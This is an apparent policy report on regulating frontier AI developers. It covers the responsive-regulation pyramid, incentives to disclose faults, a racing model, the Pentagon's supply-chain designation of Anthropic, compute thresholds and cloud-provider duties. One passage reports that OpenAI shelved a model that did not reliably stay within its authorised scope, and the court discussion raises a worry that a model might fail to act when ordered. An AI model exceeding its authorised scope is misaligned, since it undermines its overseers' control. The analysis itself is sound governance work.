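Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed a pyramid of enforcement in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Most cases stay at the base, where an inspector explains the problem and tries to persuade the firm to fix it. If that fails, the regulator sends a formal warning, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes, and at the top suspends or revokes the firm's licence. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

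Ayres and Braithwaite argue that firms, and people within the same firm, have mixed motives. A regulator that punishes everyone from the start insults those who would have complied and teaches them to do only what the law demands, while one that never goes beyond persuasion lets cynical firms and people exploit it. Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that persuasion works better when the regulator can impose a severe sanction, because the firm knows what will follow if it refuses.

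Evidence from other industries partly supports a cooperative approach to regulation. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1994) found that Australian nursing homes complied better after inspections in which officials had treated the managers as trustworthy. Cooperation without penalties was much less successful in the American chemical industry, which started a voluntary safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of the programme improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable non-members.

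Short and Toffel, in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), studied American factories that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Factories were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Factories with poor records were less likely to keep it. The evidence is observational, and regulators may place more trust in firms that are already well run. Still, the findings suggest that a regulator should inspect often, rarely threaten punishment, and rely less on promises from firms that have broken earlier ones.

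The pyramid has two weaknesses for frontier AI. First, the United States has no general licence for AI developers that a regulator could revoke, and officials would need new legal authority to use a substitute such as limiting access to rented compute. Second, escalation takes several rounds. A regulator can fine a nursing home a month after it ignores a warning, but an AI developer that ignores one might cause irreversible harm before the regulator takes the next step. For the gravest risks, a regulator would have to start higher up the pyramid, for example by requiring a model to stay isolated until its developer has fixed a fault.

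### When a firm will disclose a fault

Whether a developer volunteers information depends partly on how the penalty for disclosure compares with the expected penalty for concealment. Suppose a firm knows of a hidden fault in one of its models, and an inspector has a 20% chance of finding it. If the firm would lose $100 million when the fault is found, concealment has an expected cost of 0.2 × $100 million = $20 million. A firm that cares only about money will disclose the fault if the penalty for disclosed faults is below $20 million, and hide it if the penalty is higher.

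In general, if *p* is the chance of discovery, *F* the penalty for a concealed fault and *d* the penalty for a disclosed one, the firm discloses when:

d < p × F

If disclosure also costs the firm *b* in lost business, the condition becomes d + b < p × F. The table shows how a regulator's options change.

| Situation | Expected cost of hiding | Penalty for a disclosed fault must be below |
|---|---|---|
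| Starting case | 20 | 20 |
| Inspectors find 50% of hidden faults | 50 | 50 |
| Penalty for hidden faults doubles to 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Starting case, but disclosure costs 8 in lost business | 20 | 12 |

Forgiving every disclosed fault would weaken the incentive to prevent faults. With no penalty after disclosure, avoiding a fault saves the firm only the cost of repair and any lost business. A penalty of 15 adds 15 to that saving. The best penalty for this firm is just under 20. In practice, firms disagree about how likely they are to be caught, and one that puts the chance at 10% will hide any fault that costs more than 10 to disclose. A lower penalty leads more of the firms with low estimates to disclose, but it weakens prevention.

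The US Environmental Protection Agency has used a version of this bargain since 1995. A company that finds a violation through its own audits, reports it promptly and fixes it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rule, and repeat offenders don't qualify.

For AI, the bargain lacks a body to receive the reports. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) considers two US agencies for the job, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and notes that neither has a mandate to require reports of AI incidents. The paper proposes a voluntary clearinghouse that would pass each report to specialists who could act on it, such as a group working on cyberattacks or stolen models. The specialists would be independent of the developer that sent the report, and any staff on loan from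 developers could not work on cases involving their employers.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes offering developers a benefit instead of a discount on penalties. Developers could choose oversight by a government-authorised private body. If the body certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball wants several such bodies to compete, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Those safeguards would have to be strong because the certifiers, like many gatekeepers, could depend on their clients for income. The protection would matter little to a firm that didn't expect to lose such lawsuits.

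### How far developers cooperate

There is some evidence that developers want to be regulated. Reuters reported on 9 September 2026 that OpenAI had called for binding federal regulation (*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed Anthropic to accepting outside experts who would work inside the company as embedded evaluators and see its progress directly. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

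Companies can make statements and pledges at little immediate cost, so a regulator should give more weight to decisions that lose them money. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, and also paused some of its training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving the release meant giving up sales, but OpenAI also had its reputation to protect after the Hugging Face break-in.

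Companies that support regulation in general have often opposed specific proposals. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. A month later TIME reported, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, that the company had privately urged European officials to weaken the AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety, saying that such rules should be federal, although no such federal rules existed at the time.

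Anthropic has also weakened a commitment, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Its safety policy once said that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the version that took effect in February 2026, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A regulator that had relied on the old promise would have lost that protection without anybody breaking a law.

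A cooperative regulator is also easier to capture. It needs developers' staff to explain the technology, and may come to see safety as they do. It may also write rules that match what the largest firms already do. Embedded evaluators would burden a start-up much more than a company that had already admitted them. Critics including Ben Horowitz, an investor in AI start-ups, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents.

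A regulator that patiently persuades a firm looks, from outside, much like one the firm has captured. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting public-interest groups see what the regulator sees and take part in enforcement. Some information about models is too dangerous to share that widely, but a regulator could at least publish how many faults each developer reported and how long it took to fix them.

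### Why a willing firm may wait for its rivals

Anthropic's revised policy makes its restraint depend on its competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop (speed 0) to racing (speed 1). The state of safety research and institutions sets a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the leading firm's capability is above this threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm that keeps exactly to the threshold is "pacing" and runs no risk.

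A firm's profit grows with its own capability, at rate *α*, and shrinks as its rival's capability grows, at the lower rate *β*. If both firms slow from racing to pacing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If one slows alone, it gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. The outcome depends on how these two costs compare with *λ*, the effective hazard, which summarises the risk of disaster from racing:

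| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both race; permanent pacing can't last |
| λ between the two costs | Either both race or both pace |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing is stable; always racing is not |

One of the paper's examples sets α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9. The two costs are then 0.5 and 1, so the hazard is in the middle range. If both firms start level at the safety threshold, pacing together forever is worth 0.40 to each, measured against its initial rate of profit, and racing is worth 0.345, so both would be about 16% better off pacing. But a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down until its rival catches up and then has to race anyway. That is slightly less than it would get by racing throughout, so each firm can sincerely want a slower pace and still refuse to slow down first.

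A rule that binds both firms would solve this problem, so OpenAI could sincerely ask for regulation while competing hard without it. Faster safety progress also helps. If the hazard in this example were 0.9 at every distance above the threshold, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the costs to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing would no longer be stable. With other patterns of risk, though, racing can remain stable even if safety progress is very fast.

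Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress until they deploy a model. If the delay is *L*, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. With *g* = 0.5 and a delay of six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of risk, provided the hazard never climbs too high, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting progress inside the company, but they wouldn't guarantee restraint, because both firms racing remains a stable outcome whatever the delay.

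The model has only two firms, whereas five American developers and several Chinese ones are near the frontier, and each extra firm might refuse to slow down. It treats disaster only as lost profit, so a firm that also cared about the harm to everyone else would pace more readily than the model predicts. Nobody has measured the effective hazard for real developers, so the model can't show which range they are in.

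Developers may also be unable to coordinate without a regulator's help. Ball points out that sharing safety information directly could breach antitrust law, and that a government or private intermediary could handle the sharing for them. An agreement between rivals to slow down would carry a greater antitrust risk. A regulator that received every evaluator's reports could tell each developer whether the others were keeping to the agreed pace, without revealing their trade secrets.

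### A tool for adversaries used on Anthropic

In 2026 the US government treated one of its own suppliers much as it would a hostile one. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

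The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic, even for unrelated work. Anthropic received formal notice of the supply-chain designation on 4 March.

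In the terms used for other chokepoints, the trigger was the secretary's finding of risk, the bound parties were federal agencies and defence contractors, and the lever was access to military business. Agencies including the Treasury and NASA cut off access to Claude, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. The company estimated that it could lose at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and other military-related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 could fall by several billion dollars. A preliminary injunction suspended the measures on 26 March, before these forecasts could be tested.

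The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 to protect sensitive military computer systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product.

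On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused the 2010 law. In a four-page memo written after the public announcements, the department had justified the designation on the grounds that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. By the time of the ruling the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic had a hidden way into deployed models. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The day after the formal designation, the memo's author emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, even though the department was treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but held that it couldn't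 punish Anthropic across the rest of its business.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military decisions in wartime (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could influence its behaviour before delivery, and did not require malice (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

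According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority's main practical worry was that Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits through training, so that a defence system using Claude might fail to engage when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and had not been thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

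The government's supporters have a serious argument about who should control the armed forces. The America First Policy Institute says that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. A department that doubts whether a weapon will work as ordered has good reason to stop buying it. That justifies replacing Claude, but not forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for its own unrelated commercial work. Hegseth's announcement did forbid this, which neither law clearly allows.

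The courts also disagreed about motive. The appeals court found no causal connection between Anthropic's public advocacy and its exclusion, which the majority attributed to the failed negotiations. The deadline supports that reading, because Hegseth tied it to a contract term. But the department wrote in its memo that the risk increased when Anthropic became more hostile "through the press", and it is hard to see why a supplier's interviews would make its software more dangerous. Anthropic's refusal and its criticism probably both contributed to the exclusion.

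The majority's reading of the 2018 law could reach far beyond Anthropic, since every developer trains its models and can influence how they behave. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider would be a supply-chain risk if it said it would cut off customers who didn't pay. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* likewise describes a tool for dealing with hostile or compromised suppliers becoming one for use against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

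On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and its petition was still pending in mid-November. Until the court acts, contractors covered by the 2018 law may have to identify and report their use of Claude in government work, and stop using it there if told to. The California ruling still blocks the wider ban on dealing with Anthropic.

The blacklisting had failed to change Anthropic's behaviour by the time of Lin's ruling, since the company still hadn't accepted the department's terms. It did show other suppliers what could happen to them if they refused. The department went from negotiation to nearly the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid in three days, and Lin found nothing in the record about which milder measures it had considered.

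The damage to voluntary disclosure may last longer. Amodei had sent the department detailed emails explaining how Claude could fail, and 38 people working in AI told the California court that the government's actions threatened open debate about such risks. The department could fairly answer that it objected to the refusal of a contract term, not to a reported weakness. A safety regulator that wants similar candour from developers would do well to put that distinction in law, by barring other agencies from blacklisting a developer over a fault it disclosed.

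## Using training compute and cloud providers to reach domestic developers

A regulator that wants developers to report faults has to decide which developers must do so. The EU, California and New York all base this partly on training compute, applying certain duties to a developer only if its model took more than a stated number of FLOP to train. A government could also put duties on the cloud companies that rent chips to developers. American officials and legislators have proposed this several times, but little of it has become law.

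### Estimating training compute

The compute needed to train a standard language model depends on its number of parameters (another name for weights), *P*, and the number of tokens it trains on, *D*. The usual approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was:

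6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Austria's regulator RTR gives the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. That figure puts Llama above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but below the 10²⁶ used in California and New York. Some newer models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these *P* should include only the parameters in use.

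A developer can also estimate its training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, their maximum speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives examples in which an H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of this. At that rate, a cluster as powerful as the one that trained Astra, equivalent to around 250,000 H100s, would pass the EU's threshold in less than a day and California's in a little over nine days.

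The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly estimated 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. This margin matters little for Astra, but it gives a developer with a model near the threshold some room to choose an estimate below it.

### Fine-tuning, synthetic data and distillation

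Choosing which work to count can change the total by much more than 30%. The EU's AI Act counts cumulative compute, including compute used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and for generating synthetic data (training examples produced by a model). The European Commission's more detailed guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission says it will base enforcement on them.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) recommend counting more activities because they worry that developers will move work into any that the rules exempt.

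| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected examples | Count | Count |
| Failed experiments and discarded versions | Exclude if people only learn lessons from them | Count |
| Training a larger model to teach a smaller one | Exclude | Count, unless someone else released the larger model openly |
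| Tests that only measure or reduce risks | Exclude | Exclude |

The fourth row concerns distillation, where a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and producing its answers and training the student on them took another 5 × 10²⁴. The Commission counts only the second figure for the student, so the student is below the threshold even though the teacher is well above it. A developer could keep the teacher for internal use and sell only the student.

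Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, which reported spending less than $6 million on V3 but left out the cost of R1, the model it used as a teacher. The omitted amount may have been small, because DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000. A developer that left out the cost of a teacher as expensive as Astra would understate its spending by more.

The Commission's narrower approach is easier to apply because researchers often use one experiment to improve several models, and there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will be unclear and would require developers to submit itemised accounts that an auditor could check. They also criticise guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that would exclude discarded versions of a model. Their advice on distillation seems worth adopting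 even if a regulator rejects the rest, because the teacher model's abilities pass directly into the product.

Another company may also modify a model after its release. The Commission normally makes that company responsible for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company's additional training could exceed the EU's threshold for a whole new model without the company taking on the original developer's duties. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third mark. If the original developer does the extra training, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old.

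### The EU, California and New York

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission; test the model; assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report when releasing a model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; large developers must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
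| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar publication duties; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's threshold creates only a presumption. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below it as equally capable or influential. The Commission won't accept safety measures as grounds for an exemption, since a dangerous model with good safeguards still needs supervision. The developer must also meet its obligations while the Commission considers its argument.

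California's SB 53 defines a frontier model partly by a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it doesn't cover a model below that threshold, however capable. The law also uses a revenue test to identify the largest developers, which must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. This requirement is relevant to the period when only OpenAI's staff could use Astra.

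The EU's notification duty can apply even earlier. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and the Commission expects the developer to estimate the total training compute before starting the main training run. The developer can make this estimate because it has to reserve chips in advance, and the regulator gets more warning than any test of the finished model's abilities could give.

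The Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 29 August 2026, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). One set went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models, and concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Developers whose models were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

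### Whether compute still predicts capability

The case for these thresholds depends on larger training runs producing more capable models. For pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, researchers have found a regular relationship between compute and loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version:

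L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the rest, so going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP lowers that part from 0.143 to 0.100. A regulator can be fairly confident that the larger model predicts text better, but can't tell from the formula whether it has become able to design a pathogen.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that the relationship might stop being useful. Leading developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, and some researchers thought good training data was running out. Developers were improving models by other methods, including reinforcement learning and giving models longer to reason. OpenAI later trained Astra in what it described as its largest run, so it evidently still found scale worth paying for. However,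 the size of the run doesn't show how much of it was pretraining.

Compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards the EU and California thresholds, but 6 × P × D will leave out much of it if D includes only the pretraining data. Each token the model generates while attempting tasks takes about two operations per parameter. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B generated 10 trillion tokens of attempts, generating them would take about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost enough to reach the EU's threshold. A regulator should therefore ask for the compute used in each phase of training.

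Inference-time compute is a bigger gap. Users can often get better answers by letting a model reason for longer or make several attempts, which adds nothing to its training compute. Gundlach and colleagues describe a theory in which inference compute can substitute for training compute. A developer could then stay below a training threshold and use more compute on each answer. This would be expensive for a service with a billion users, but affordable for someone who needed only one dangerous answer. Caputo notes that the AI Act refers to compute used for training, and that this wording would need quite a broad reading to cover inference.

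### How a threshold decays

Developers also learn to get more from the same compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that needs C₀ FLOP today will need only this much after *t* years:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

If training efficiency triples each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train takes 10²⁶ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later. Developers can then train a model as dangerous as one California would have covered while staying well below the state's threshold.

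Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) that algorithmic efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year. That paper found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, or roughly 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
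|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 5.3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 × 10²³ |

The training compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls from California's threshold to the EU's in between 1.4 and 3.9 years. These estimates measure efficiency at predicting text, and progress on a particular dangerous skill could be faster or slower.

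### The argument of "Meek Models"

Gundlach and colleagues go further, arguing that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the best models, even if the richest developers keep spending more. They compare two developers that each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. For both developers, hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8. One keeps spending $1,000 per model, while the other multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year.

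With the paper's formula and values, the difference in loss between their models peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. It falls to about 0.09 after ten years, although the richer developer's budget is by then more than 300,000 times larger. Both models are approaching the same minimum loss, and the richer developer got most of its improvement early.

If this is right, thresholds are useful to governments only for the limited period in which a few large companies have the most dangerous capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues call this period a "governance window" and suggest that trusted organisations use it to develop safety measures before the capabilities become widespread. They think that governments would then need to monitor many more systems or regulate something else, such as data or algorithms.

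The step from loss to capability is the weakest part of the argument. The paper points out that very little text requires arithmetic, so a model could learn arithmetic with almost no change in its average loss. A small advantage could also decide a contest between a hacker's model and a defender's. A model trained by reinforcement learning isn't just imitating human text, so it may not be approaching the same limit.

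Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the best have been catching up with the best models overall on a test of knowledge and reasoning. But a model that is cheap to run may have been very expensive to train, or may have been trained using an expensive model's outputs. With parameter counts as a rough substitute for training budgets, the gap seemed constant or growing. Gundlach and other colleagues later found, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), that efficiency had improved much more slowly for small models than people had assumed. That makes it less likely that the $1,000 developer will catch up soon.

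The slower decay in the table above doesn't depend on any of this. Even if small developers never reach the frontier, they can still reach the level that worried legislators when they chose the 10²⁶ threshold.

### Keeping thresholds current

The threshold should fall as efficiency improves if legislators meant "frontier" to cover every model above a fixed level of risk, but rise as training runs grow if they meant only the most advanced models. Gundlach and colleagues cite a fivefold yearly increase in the compute used for the largest models between 2010 and 2022. Starting from 10²⁵ in 2023, a threshold that grew at that rate would have reached about 1.3 × 10²⁷ by 2026, while one that fell threefold a year would be at 3.7 × 10²³, more than 3,000 times lower.

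The AI Act is closer to the second meaning, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Its threshold is therefore probably too low. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it hadn't committed to doing so. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 but left work on the other criteria for systemic risk until later. Raising the threshold without developing those criteria would make the Commission less able to identify a dangerous model that used little compute.

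One solution is to let an agency adjust the threshold. The Commission can do this without a new act of the European Parliament, and Casper and colleagues recommend updates every three or six months. Adjusting the threshold this way is harder in the US. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, and may require clear authority from Congress for major decisions. A federal law would therefore have to give the agency explicit power to change the threshold. California's SB 53 has a state department recommend changes to the definitions each year, but leaves the decision to the legislature.

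Another solution is to define the covered models by capability. An early version of SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and also any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much in 2024. The second test would have continued to cover models of that capability even as training them took less compute. The legislature later replaced this test with a cost requirement that could only narrow the law, and the governor vetoed the bill.

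Developers can't run capability tests until a model exists, the tests become outdated as models improve, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation has no reason to look hard for dangerous abilities. Compute is still the better trigger for an early notification, but test results combined with official designation are better for deciding which models need the strictest supervision. The EU has the legal powers to run such a system. California's SB 53 doesn't use test results or designation to select models, so a dangerous model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would escape it entirely.

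### What cloud companies could be required to do

All these laws rely on developers to count their own compute. A cloud company could check the count, because it knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 28 million H100-hours at the chip's maximum speed for the 16-bit calculations common in training, or about 14 million for 8-bit calculations, which are twice as fast. A customer that has used fewer than 14 million H100-hours can't have passed the threshold on that company's machines, so the regulator could ask for reports only on customers above this level.

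*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests duties for cloud companies that go beyond checking numbers. The simplest is to identify customers, much as banks do. Before renting out a very large cluster, a cloud company would find out who the customer is, who controls it and what it plans to do. These checks would add little for OpenAI, which regulators already know, but would be more useful if an unknown company rented thousands of chips on behalf of someone else.

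To report large runs, a cloud company has to know what its chips are doing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the same research for the claim that cloud companies can distinguish training from inference. Telling safety research from work on more capable models is harder. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, model development and customers, so a report on what its chips were doing in March may be out of date by April. Anthropic also splits its work between two clouds for commercial reasons. A developer could do the same to stay below the reporting level on each, so the regulator would have to combine the reports.

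The strongest duty is to suspend service to a developer that breaks the rules. Cloud companies' contracts often allow this already. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, because of violent posts, and Parler was offline for about a month before it found another host. A frontier developer would need much longer to replace a cluster of 100,000 chips. Suspending a training run would delay a product, but suspending inference would cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, so a rule should treat the two separately. It should also leave the decision to a regulator or court, because a cloud company acting alone might cut off a developer over even a slight risk of liability.

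Most of these duties are still proposals, at least for a cloud company's domestic customers:

| Duty | Status |
|---|---|
| Refuse service to people and firms under US sanctions | Law |
| Check who is using advanced American chips in foreign data centres | Law since 19 November 2026, as part of export controls |
| Identify foreign customers of American clouds and report their large training runs | Proposed by the Commerce Department in January 2024 |
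| Identify customers renting enough compute to train a covered model, keep records, and be able to shut them down | In SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024 |
| Verify what domestic customers are training and suspend those who break safety rules | Research proposal |

The third row came from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked before the Commerce Department had finished the rule. The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their duties on developers and don't require cloud companies to monitor them.

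### Whether cloud companies would make good gatekeepers

Kraakman's first condition rules out using a cloud company where fining the developer would work, as it should if OpenAI or Anthropic files a safety report late. Involving the cloud company makes more sense if the developer is hiding behind a shell company, or if a training run is so dangerous that someone must stop it before a court could impose a fine. It is also reasonable to have the cloud company check how much compute the developer used, because it already keeps those records for billing and the check would cost little.

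Cloud companies are less certain to act against their best customers, especially those they partly own. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, so each would lose both cloud revenue and investment value by suspending the developer it backs.

A cloud company that builds its own models has the opposite temptation, because it could use safety checks to delay a rival's training run or learn about its plans. Google is in this position because it rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it, and so is SpaceXAI now that Anthropic rents Colossus 1. Google is also an investor in Anthropic, so it has both conflicts, and it is hard to predict which would matter more.

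A regulator could reduce these problems by leaving the cloud company little to decide. The company would report chip-hours above a fixed level directly to the regulator, and staff who prepared the reports could not share them with the company's own model developers or investment managers. The company would suspend a customer only on the regulator's order. Occasional audits could compare the reports with electricity use and billing records. The company's role would be much like that of a bank reporting large cash deposits, and it would not have to judge whether a customer is safe.

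Reports from outside cloud companies would not cover developers that run their own data centres. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had about 52% of the compute in Epoch's five-developer comparison at the end of 2025, and they mostly use chips that their own companies own. If only outside cloud companies had to report, OpenAI and Anthropic would face checks that their largest competitors avoided, and developers would have another reason to build data centres instead of renting capacity. Whoever operates the data centre should therefore have to report large training runs, even when the operator is also the developer. Google would then be reporting on its own runs, so the regulator would need its own inspectors to check the figures independently.

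## Using specialised talent: restrictions, protection and collective voice

Google can train Gemini without renting chips from anyone, but not without researchers and engineers. These people could describe a training run to a regulator, refuse to work on it, or resign. A government can restrict where they work and what they share, or protect them when they speak up. Restrictions are the weaker option for domestic regulation, because researchers change employers easily and have rights that make them harder to control than chips.

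### Scarce skills and mobile staff

Many engineers can train a small language model, but far fewer have kept a training run going across 100,000 chips or can tell which ideas from small experiments will still work in huge ones. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, the most coveted researchers also attract other scientists, so one departure can lead to several more.

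Developers pay a lot for these skills. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that some top OpenAI researchers could earn more than $10 million a year. OpenAI reportedly offered bonuses above $2 million and extra equity worth $20 million or more to stop staff from joining a start-up run by one of its co-founders.

Even so, a laboratory rarely depends on one person. All eight researchers who wrote the 2017 Transformer paper had left Google before it released Gemini in December 2023. Google still paid more than $2 billion for a deal that brought back one of them, Noam Shazeer, and part of his start-up's team. In June 2026 Shazeer announced that he was leaving again, for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, said he was moving from Google DeepMind to Anthropic.

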